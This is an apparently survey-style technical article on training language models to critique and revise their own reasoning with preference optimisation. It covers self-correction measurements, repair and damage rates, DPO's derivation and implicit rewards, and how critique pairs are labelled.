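# Preference optimisation for training language models to critique and revise their own reasoning

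## What self-critique and revision are, and how they are measured

A language model can answer a problem, critique its answer, and then revise it. Researchers call this self-correction or self-refinement, and have tried both prompting and training models to do it. One training method, preference optimisation, uses pairs of critiques of the same answer, or pairs of revised answers, with the better one in each pair labelled. Training makes the better text more probable relative to the worse one. Most direct tests use models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small compared with commercial systems, on problems in mathematics, logic and code, where a program can check the final answer. It is still largely unknown how far the results carry over to larger models or to questions without a checkable answer.

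### Four texts and a planted error

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a teacher has left after buying 7 boxes of 12 and giving away 15. It writes "7 × 12 = 74, and 74 − 15 = 59, so 59 pencils remain." This is its *first attempt*, the reasoning and answer it produces before any critique. The multiplication is wrong, but the subtraction is correct given that wrong number.

A *critique* is a text about what is right or wrong in an attempt. It may come from the model that made the attempt or from another model. A good critique here would be "7 × 12 is 84, not 74; the subtraction is fine." A *reflection* is a critique that the model writes of its own attempt, usually with a plan for fixing it: "I lost a ten in the multiplication. I will multiply 7 by 10 and by 2, add the results, and subtract 15 again." A *revision* is a new attempt that the model writes with the first attempt, and usually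 a critique, in its context: "70 + 14 = 84, and 84 − 15 = 69, so 69 pencils remain."

A model can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another. It may reach the correct answer, 69, after a critique that wrongly blamed the subtraction, because it worked the problem again. It may also repeat the wrong answer, 74, after a critique that identified the error exactly. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured error detection, location and correction separately in three models and found that they did not rise and fall together. Claude detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% of them, and hints about where the error was made all three models worse at correcting it. A correct revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique before it was good.

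Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, may question and correct a step within a single response, which makes it harder to tell where one attempt ends and the next begins. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, looked for responses in which a model took a wrong path, corrected itself and reached the right answer. They found at most 35 among 4,800 responses from any standard model, and more than 600 from each reasoning model. A reasoning model's first attempt may therefore already contain a revision. Two-turn methods ignore this revision and treat the first attempt as finished when the model commits to an answer.

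### Policy, reference model and preference pair

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a given context. The model being trained, viewed as this probability distribution, is called the *policy*. Researchers usually also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the *reference model*, to measure how far training has moved the policy.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the policy to imitate example texts. For the pencil problem, a training example would give the question and the faulty first attempt as context, and the good critique as the text to reproduce. A *preference pair* adds a bad critique. It holds two texts for the same context, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The chosen text might be the critique above, and the rejected one "The multiplication is correct, but 74 − 15 is 61." Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a loss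 for training on such pairs without a separate model to score each text.

### From trained critics to prompted self-correction

Interest in critiques began with helping people check what models write. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) fine-tuned models on human-written critiques, mostly of short summaries. Evaluators who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. The researchers also defined the tasks that later methods train: critiquing an answer, revising it with a critique, and revising it without one. In one artificial task, the model added two six-digit numbers, and a valid critique identified a wrong digit and gave its correct value. For 505,579 + 900,050, the critique was that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. Checking one digit takes less work than doing the whole sum, which is the basic reason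 to hope that a model can find faults in its own wrong answers.

Revision improved the larger models' summaries but did little for those of the small models. Sampling eight revisions without any critique and keeping the one the model scored highest may have worked better than revising from critiques. Anthropic built critique and revision into its Constitutional AI method in the same year.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) has a model revise its answers without any training. The model answers, gives specific feedback on the answer when prompted, and then rewrites the answer using that feedback, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks, from dialogue to code, but mathematics was an exception. On school word problems, GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. The problem was the feedback, which in ChatGPT's case amounted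 to "everything looks good" for 94% of the answers. When an outside source identified which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

Later that year, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested models without the outside source, a setting they called intrinsic self-correction. They prompted each model to answer, review its answer, and answer again. On 200 questions from GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Llama-2, a 70-billion-parameter open model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Rewording the review prompt changed the size of the loss but did not remove it.

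Their explanation was that the models could not judge their own reasoning, so asking them to look for problems could make them abandon a good answer. They also found a fault in an earlier comparison. In one Self-Refine task, which required the model to write a text using a long list of given words, the feedback prompt had explained the task better than the first prompt. With a fuller first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

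Failures like these became the standard argument for training models to correct themselves. For example, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) starts from this argument.

### Two accuracies and two rates

The simplest measure is the change in accuracy from the first turn to the second. This change can be small even when revision alters many answers, because corrections and new errors offset each other. The *repair rate* is the share of wrong first answers that revision makes right, and the *damage rate* is the share of right first answers that it makes wrong. Many papers follow Kumar and colleagues and instead report repaired and damaged problems as shares of *all* problems. Dividing the repaired share by the proportion of first answers that were wrong gives the repair rate, and dividing the damaged share by the proportion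 that were right gives the damage rate.

Let A be the first accuracy, r the repair rate and d the damage rate. A share A of the problems starts right, and 1 − d of these stay right. A share 1 − A starts wrong, and r of these become right. Adding the two groups gives:

second accuracy = A(1 − d) + (1 − A)r

Subtracting A leaves the change in accuracy, (1 − A)r − Ad. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived the same formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, where they call 1 − d the "confidence level" and r the "critique score". The formula follows from counting answers, so it holds for any set of problems that a model answers twice, regardless of how the model works.

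Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer GRPO*, report a bad case, which served as the baseline for their own training method. They prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, to correct itself. Their results table gives the benchmark as MATH, but the test set was MATH500, a selection of 500 competition problems from that larger collection. Accuracy fell from 65.1% to 52.7%, with 2.6% of all problems repaired and 15.0% damaged. Scaled to 1,000 problems, 651 answers started right and 150 of them turned wrong, while 26 of the 349 wrong answers turned right, and 651 − 150 + 26 = 527. The damage rate is 150/651, or about 23%. The repair rate is 26/349, or about 7%. (Ding and colleagues describe the 65.1% in one place as the accuracy of the initial response and in another as the accuracy after a first correction prompt. The rates are correct for the step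 between the two measurements either way.)

Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when repairs equal damages, which requires r = Ad/(1 − A). Here the required r is 150/349, or about 43%, so the model would have had to repair nearly six times as many errors as it did.

The factor A/(1 − A) rises with first accuracy, from 3 at 75% to 19 at 95% (Reitich, 2026, *Correction and Corruption*). A model that starts at 95% and spoils more than one in nineteen of its right answers will lose accuracy overall, even if it repairs every error. Further rounds of revision need not help. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to repeated revision by assuming that both rates stay constant from round to round. Under that assumption, accuracy settles at r/(r + d), which is about 24% with the Qwen model's rates.

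### What the rates look like in practice

Newer measurements show that prompted revision no longer fails everywhere. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models and found significant gains on every benchmark when they pooled the models. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and found more mixed results. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. The table compares a few of these results with older ones, all in percentages. The last column gives the repair rate the model needed to break even.

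| Model and test | Source | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Damage rate | Repair rate | Break-even repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 71.0 | 78.1 | 8.3 | 44.9 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 93.6 | 92.1 | 3.2 | 23.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Ding and colleagues | 65.1 | 52.7 | 23.0 | 7.4 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3 | 88.2 | 5.4 | 35.0 | 45.6 |
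| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | Stav and colleagues | 75.6 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | Stav and colleagues | 35.0 | 34.5 | 37.9 | 19.6 | 20.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than Llama3-8B did, but it still lost accuracy because it had so few errors to fix. The two rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 show how much the results depend on the task. Solving a SAT problem means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and a proposed solution is easy to check against the formula. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, many of which offer no such check. Stav and colleagues had other models rate how checkable each BBEH task was, and more checkable tasks tended to show larger gains (rank correlation 0.65).

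Large gains from revision deserve some suspicion. Zhang reports that revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.4% to 43.0%, correcting 381 wrong answers and making 44 correct ones wrong. Yet Yang and colleagues had measured a first-answer accuracy of 71.0% on the same test for the older Llama3-8B. Much of the newer model's gain may therefore come from fixing first answers that were badly prompted or badly recorded, a problem similar to the one Huang and colleagues had found in Self-Refine.

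Prompts alone mostly raise or lower the repair and damage rates together. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B to look for errors, its average repair rate over three tests rose from 29% to 49%, but its damage rate also rose, from 9% to 32%. A prompt that stressed confidence instead lowered the rates to 15% and 4%. Compared with ordinary SFT, fine-tuning on examples that started from both right and wrong first answers raised the repair rate and lowered the damage rate. This contrast is a better argument for training than the fact that prompting sometimes lowers accuracy.

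However, the training has to target the decision to keep or change an answer. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) showed models a competing answer and its reasoning from another model. Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53% of the time when it was right and the challenger was wrong, compared with 84% when the challenger was right. Reinforcement learning for accuracy alone improved the model's first answers, but it still gave up correct answers at about the same rate as before.

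### Why an oracle verifier flatters a method

An *oracle verifier* checks the model's first answer against the known correct answer, and the model revises only if that answer is wrong. This makes d zero, so the formula reduces to A + (1 − A)r and accuracy cannot fall, however poor the critiques are.

Huang and colleagues ran the same models with and without the oracle. GPT-4's accuracy on the GSM8K sample rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the oracle and fell to 89.0% without it. Reitich calculated that nine of the 200 first answers were wrong and that GPT-4 must have repaired exactly four of them with the oracle, which prevents damage to correct answers. Reitich also calculated that GPT-4's net loss of eight correct answers in the first round without the oracle could reflect anything from no repairs and 8 damaged answers to nine repairs and 17 damaged answers. If a study publishes only the two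 accuracies, the repair rate can be completely undetermined.

GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the oracle, but replacing rejected answers with random guesses would have raised it to about 88%. Each question has five options, so picking at random from those the oracle had not yet rejected would correct half of the errors in the two rounds that Huang and colleagues allowed.

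The same issue affects studies of trained reflection. *ReflectEvo* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on their own reflections, and in its main tests the models revised an answer only when the reference answer showed it was wrong. Before this training, Llama-3-8B improved from 30.2% to 38.8% on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, by trying the flagged questions again. With a written reflection before the second try, it reached only 36.2%. The fair baseline for a trained reflector in this setup is therefore 38.8%.

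Li and colleagues also replaced the oracle with the untrained model's own judgement of its answers. The score of a version trained on reflection and revision together through SFT fell from 43.8% to 32.8%. A version trained on them in separate stages rose from 49.4% to 50.2%, and two versions trained with DPO each lost a little over one point. The oracle's contribution varies too much between methods for readers to correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

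An experiment that starts only from wrong answers can be one-sided in this way even without an explicit oracle. Kim and colleagues cut off failed solutions partway, inserted short expressions of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?", and recovered around 15% of them. This is a repair rate, and the experiment could not measure damage to correct solutions because it included none.

Some checks are legitimately available when people use a model, such as a program's tests or the formula in a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem. Known answers can also legitimately be used in training. Kumar and colleagues scored attempts against known answers during training but withheld them at test time, so the results could still show revisions that made answers worse.

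## How a pair of critiques becomes an implicit reward

A preference pair records which of two critiques is better, but not by how much. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which turns such pairs into a training loss, as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first use preference pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that scores texts, and then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to write texts that score higher. DPO has the same goal but trains the policy directly on the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their derivation does not depend on the kind of text, so it also applies to critiques, provided that both critiques in a pair have the same context.

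### From a reward to a loss

Let x be the context in which the model writes a critique: the question, the first attempt, and any feedback such as a failed test. Let c be a critique, and let π(c | x) and π_ref(c | x) be the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give it. Suppose for now that some reward r(x, c) measures how good the critique is. For each context, training should maximise

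average of r(x, c) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over the critiques that the policy writes. The second term is the divergence penalty, and β sets its strength. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(c | x) / π_ref(c | x)] over the same critiques. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the policy moves away from it.

This problem has an exact solution:

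π\*(c | x) = π_ref(c | x) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each critique by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(c | x) · exp(r(x, c)/β) over every possible critique, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that π\* is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, c) = β log[π\*(c | x) / π_ref(c | x)] + β log Z(x)

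Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term is at most zero, and equals zero only when π = π\*.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every critique that the model could write. However, the equation for the reward is still useful, because preferences depend only on differences between rewards. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired choices, gives the probability that a judge prefers c₁ to c₂ as

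P(c₁ preferred to c₂) = σ(r(x, c₁) − r(x, c₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The term β log Z(x) in the equation above is the same for both rewards, so it cancels when we take their difference.

DPO then puts the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π\*. The *implicit reward* of a critique is r̂(x, c) = β log[π_θ(c | x) / π_ref(c | x)]. For a chosen critique c⁺ and a rejected critique c⁻, the loss is

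loss = −log σ(r̂(x, c⁺) − r̂(x, c⁻))

The loss is low when the implicit rewards make the recorded choice probable. Computing it requires only the log-probabilities of the two critiques under the two models, with no reward model or new samples. The link to the KL penalty is weaker than the derivation may suggest. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that it holds at the optimum but not during training.

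### Why both critiques must address the same first attempt

The cancellation fails if the two critiques comment on different attempts. With contexts x and x′, the reward difference keeps an extra term, β[log Z(x) − log Z(x′)], which nobody can calculate. Z is large where the reference model already tends to write high-reward critiques, which it might do for an attempt containing "7 × 12 = 74" but not for a long proof with a subtle gap. Pairing a good critique of the multiplication with a poor critique of the proof would therefore mix critique quality with the difficulty of the attempts. The DPO loss has no term for difficulty, so training would treat the whole difference as a difference in critique quality.

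Preference pairs determine implicit rewards only up to an unknown constant for each context. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any function of the context to the reward changes neither the preferences within that context nor the best policy. If a critique of one attempt has an implicit reward of 0.2 and a critique of another attempt has 0.1, the first is not necessarily better, because the attempts are different contexts. Anyone who uses implicit rewards to select critiques should compare only critiques of the same attempt.

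Developers can meet the condition by sampling several critiques of the same first attempt. If the context is only the question, they can also compare whole transcripts, each with its own first attempt and critique. This is mathematically valid, but the preference then covers the attempt as well as the critique, and the pair doesn't show which of them led to the label.

### The gradient and a worked case

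The gradient of the loss shows what one training step does:

−β · σ(r̂(x, c⁻) − r̂(x, c⁺)) · [∇ log π_θ(c⁺ | x) − ∇ log π_θ(c⁻ | x)]

Training moves against the gradient, so the part in square brackets pushes the probability of the chosen critique up and that of the rejected one down. The factor σ(r̂(x, c⁻) − r̂(x, c⁺)) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward strongly favours the rejected critique, and close to 0 when it strongly favours the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the language model could degenerate. The reference model affects the weight but not the direction of the push.

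The log-probability of a critique is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the words or word pieces that the model writes one at a time. If two critiques open with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel exactly, so the update comes from every token from the first difference onward. In "7 × 12 is 84, not 74; the subtraction is fine", the tokens in the remark about subtraction get the same weight as those in the correction, even if only the correction made the critique better.

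Suppose β = 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratio log[π_θ/π_ref] is +2 for the chosen critique and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen critique, and about one-twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The modelled probability of the recorded preference is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47, and the weight on the next step is 0.38. Before training, when both log-ratios were zero, the probability was 0.5, the loss 0.69 and the weight 0.5.

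The loss depends only on the margin, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same numbers, even though the chosen critique would be less probable than before training. This problem is known as likelihood displacement.

### A correct ranking does not make a good critique likely

Training on critique pairs could improve how accurately the implicit reward ranks two finished critiques, how accurately the model states in writing which one is better, or how well it writes critiques itself. Users mostly want good critiques, but the DPO loss measures only the ranking by implicit reward.

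The implicit reward can rank a pair correctly while the policy remains far more likely to write the rejected critique. Suppose the reference model gave the rejected critique e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the probability of the chosen one. This ratio is not extreme for long texts, since each extra token lowers the probability of the whole. The training in the worked case reduced this gap from 10 log units to 5, so the rejected critique is still about 148 times as probable as the chosen one.

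Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that if the rejected text starts with a log-probability k higher than the chosen text's, the chosen text becomes at least as probable exactly when the loss falls to −log σ(βk) or lower. For k = 10 and β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.31, well below the 0.47 in the example.

They also measured how often this happens. In one DPO run on Anthropic's dialogue preferences with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the model initially ranked incorrectly had been corrected by the point of lowest validation loss. Models trained by other groups showed the same weakness. Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the preferred text the higher probability in 42% of pairs from one validation set, or 54% after adjusting for length. With perfect optimisation, the typical figures would have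 been 99% and 98%.

Early in training, the share of the model's own answers that GPT-4 preferred rose with ranking accuracy, but later it fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. These experiments used general preference data, and critiques that one model samples for the same attempt may start out closer in probability. Even so, a falling DPO loss on critique pairs is not evidence that the model writes better critiques.

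A model's implicit reward can rank answers correctly even when the model cannot generate them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, where they trained Pythia-1B on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. Each training pair contained a valid route and an invalid one for the same graph. After training, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the network did not produce a single valid route, even for the graphs it had trained on.

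The researchers also proved that this can happen in general. An implicit reward can put every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this factor is 148, so if the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the policy might still write one only about once in seven million.

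Critiquing school arithmetic is much easier than finding Hamiltonian cycles, but the same limit applies when the reference model almost never identifies the real error. DPO may then produce an implicit reward that favours the right critique, even though the policy hardly ever writes it.

### How well the implicit reward generalises

Developers can also use implicit rewards to label new pairs and then train again on those pairs. This works only if the rewards rank new texts correctly. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which add a scoring layer to a language model. They used models of 2 and 7 billion parameters and data from chat, instruction following and summarisation. On new examples from the training source, the two did about equally well. On data from other sources,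 the explicit model did better in more than 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at worst.

Small differences in accuracy can matter when the labels are used for further training. Lin and colleagues started with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that, after one round of DPO, won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a test of instruction following. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9% with labels from the explicit model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

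Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's reliance on specific wording. The reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability lowers those of the alternatives at the same position. Training that favours "7 × 12 is 84" may therefore make "the product should be 84" less probable, although both make the same correction. An explicit reward model instead scores an internal representation of the whole text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

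The effect can be strong. In a small experiment, researchers wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained models to prefer agreement. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training had therefore pushed the implicit rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

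Results on larger datasets were more mixed. The table shows ranking accuracy (%) averaged across six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback is a collection of chat preferences, and RewardMATH contains correct and incorrect mathematical solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New examples from the same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
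| UltraFeedback | The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New examples from the same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, so it does not always generalise poorly. In its worst result, which is more relevant to critiques, it was trained on one set of mathematical solutions and scored close to chance on another, where the explicit model was almost perfect. Neither group tested critiques, but a real error can be described in many ways, and a reward tied to wording may be unreliable on descriptions that were not in its training data.

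### Training on pairs of written verdicts

A model can also judge two answers in writing, by comparing them, giving reasons and naming the better one. Because such a judgement is text, developers can put two judgements of the same answers into a DPO pair. Both judgements then share the same context, which contains the question and the two answers, so the normalising constant cancels.

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) uses this method to train a judge called Con-J. The model writes several judgements of one pair of answers, for which the better answer is already known. Judgements that pick the better answer serve as chosen texts, and those that pick the other answer or state no clear preference serve as rejected texts. Training pairs every correct judgement with every failed one, so three correct judgements and five failed ones yield 15 pairs. If repeated sampling gives only correct or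 only failed judgements, a prompt with a hint produces the other kind.

Other methods use another model to help build the pairs. In *FairJudge* (2026), a stronger teacher model writes the chosen judgement, and the current judge or a weaker one writes the rejected one. This needs no known verdict, but the two judgements differ in authorship as well as quality. Because implicit rewards closely follow wording, the judge may partly learn to copy the teacher's style. *Think-J* (2025) uses a separately trained critic model to help build pairs of reasoned judgements, and combines DPO with supervised fine-tuning.

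*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a system that needs no teacher or known answers. It started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on human-ranked responses. In each round, the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every response 11 times, giving a score out of five each time. To train the model's judging, the researchers selected, for each prompt, the response whose scores varied most. The same model, prompted as a "meta-judge", then compared the judgements of that response in pairs. It compared each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position. The comparisons produced a chess-style rating for each judgement, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated judgements formed a DPO pair. The meta-judge also favoured long judgements, so the researchers removed pairs in which the preferred judgement was too long.

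Over four rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. A version trained only on pairs of responses reached 35.5%, so the judgement pairs seem to have added about four points. But the lead was unsteady, growing from 0.6 points after the third round to 4.0 after the fourth, even though only the first two rounds included judgement pairs. The test used another model to grade the responses, so the gain is only indirect evidence about the quality of the judgements.

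These methods label a judgement mainly by its verdict or by another model's assessment of it. A judgement can give the right answer for a bad reason, just as a correct revision can follow a mistaken critique.

### Training a model to solve or to check

If writing and judging are separate abilities, training one need not improve the other. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) tested this in *Forward versus Backward*. They started from Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and used 2,000 training problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The model attempted each problem up to five times, to produce both correct and incorrect solutions. A "forward" pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. A "backward" pair contained two checks of the same proposed answer, one ending in the right verdict (PASS or FAIL) and the other in the wrong one.

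The researchers trained one model on each kind of pair with DPO, for one epoch at β = 0.1, and updated about 0.25% of the parameters. In testing, each model answered each problem and then checked its own answer. The test had 350 problems for the forward and untrained models and 250 for the backward model. The counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages.

| Model | First accuracy | Wrong answers marked FAIL | Right answers marked FAIL | FAIL verdicts that were correct |
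|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.1% | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 39 of 291 (13.4%) | 40 of 79 (51%) |
| Forward | 86.6% | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Backward | 83.6% | 19 of 41 (46.3%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |

Forward training raised accuracy by 3.5 points, while backward training left it almost unchanged. More surprisingly, both kinds of training made the models miss more of their own errors. The untrained model caught about two-thirds of its wrong answers, but the trained models caught fewer than half. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training makes models more confident in their own output.

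They also conclude that backward training improved the calibration of the checks, because it cut false alarms from 13.4% to 4.3%, but it seems mainly to have made FAIL verdicts rarer. The share of FAIL verdicts fell from 23% to 11%, and a model can cut false alarms simply by writing FAIL less often. A measure from signal detection theory, d′, shows how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones, independently of its overall tendency to write FAIL. On these figures, d′ is about 1.57 for the untrained model, 1.62 after backward training and 1.14 after forward training. The drop in FAIL verdicts may come from the mix of training pairs, since most of the chosen checks would have ended in PASS if most of the proposed answers were correct.

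The samples are too small to support many firm conclusions. If the two sets of test problems are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gain from forward training runs from about −2 to +9 points. The evidence is strong for the drop in false alarms but only moderate for the drops in detected errors. The models also checked different sets of answers, and the errors that remained after forward training may have been harder to spot. The checking prompt contained the problem and the proposed answer but not the reasoning, so the study tested verdicts on answers, not critiques of reasoning.

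The results still matter for revision. If a model revises only the answers it has marked FAIL, its repair rate cannot exceed the share of wrong answers it marks, and its damage rate cannot exceed the share of right answers it marks. Backward training lowered the limit on repair from 68% to 46% and the limit on damage from 13% to 4%.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over critiques. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible contexts and critiques, so changing the probability of one critique also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, argue that this breaks DPO's equivalence with RLHF. Only some reward functions can then be written as an implicit reward. If the true reward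 is not among them, DPO learns the closest one, and which one is closest depends on how often each comparison appears in the data.

Their counterexample uses three critiques, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, t, and assigns them probabilities proportional to e^t, e^−t and 1. At t = 0 all three are equally likely. Raising t makes A more probable and B less probable, and no value of t makes both A and B more probable than C.

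Suppose that nearly all the pairs compare A with C. A usually wins, so DPO raises t. At t = 0.2, the probabilities are 40% for A, 27% for B and 33% for C. Training on accurate preferences has made the best critique less likely and lowered the average reward from 2 to 1.94. If most pairs had compared A with B, DPO would have lowered t and made B more likely. Unlimited data and perfect optimisation would not prevent this problem, because it comes from the policy's limits and the mix of comparisons. RLHF with an accurate reward model would not lower the average reward here.

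The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each text in the training pairs when computing the loss. The offsets can account for the part of the preferences that the policy cannot express, so that this part no longer distorts the policy. Unrestricted offsets could account for all of the preferences, so a penalty restricts them to changes that, near the reference model, would not affect which policy is best.

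In experiments on three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO generally did better than DPO. For example, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. On the mathematics questions, it rose from 11.8% to 16.5% with DPO and to 22.3% with AuxDPO. When training and test questions both came from MMLU-Pro, the difference in mathematics was smaller, with 29.0% for DPO and 30.8% for AuxDPO. None of the tests involved critiques. The theory covers large values of β, where the policy stays close to the reference model.

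The objection also assumes that RLHF has a good reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO when the reward model, the policy or both may be limited. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the best behaviour, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and drawing fresh pairs from the current policy may not close the gap. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are limited, either method can do better. With finite data, RLHF has a further advantage if the true reward depends on only a few features, because a reward model can then learn it from fewer examples.

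For critiques, the strength of this objection to DPO therefore depends on how accurate the available reward is. If a program can check the answers that follow from a critique, the reward may be accurate enough for RLHF to avoid the failure in the counterexample. The objection is weaker when the quality of a critique is a matter of opinion, because the reward model will then have errors of its own.

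## Deciding which of two critiques is better

DPO treats the labels in its training pairs as correct, so what a model learns about critiquing depends on how someone decided which critique was better. Researchers have used four criteria: whether the revision after the critique was correct, whether a judge model rated the critique better, whether a stronger model wrote it, and whether it leads to better revisions on average.

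The criteria can rank the same pair differently. Suppose one critique in the pencil problem correctly identifies the multiplication error, and another wrongly blames the subtraction and tells the model to start over. If starting over leads to the correct answer, 69, while a careless slip makes the revision after the first critique wrong, an outcome label ranks the false critique higher. A judge that reads both critiques would probably prefer the true one. Averaging over many revisions would reduce the effect of the careless slip, but it could still rank the false critique first if this model does better by starting over than by making a targeted repair.

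### Outcome labels and judge labels side by side

Li and colleagues compared the first two criteria in ReflectEvo, their study of small models trained on their own reflections. A model answers a question, and a program checks the answer against the reference answer. If it is wrong, the same model writes a reflection and then a revision. To vary the reflections, the researchers wrote 32 instructions that combine different ways of checking the failed solution, locating the error and planning the fix. They used five or six per dataset and sampled twice with each, so a wrong answer could receive ten to twelve reflections. Only about 14% of the revisions were correct.

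The study used three models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and questions from 17 datasets. The published total of 461,799 training samples combines three training sets. According to the sizes listed for each benchmark, these contain 60,728 successful reflections for SFT, 279,458 pairs labelled by outcome and 121,613 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The same reflection can appear in more than one set.

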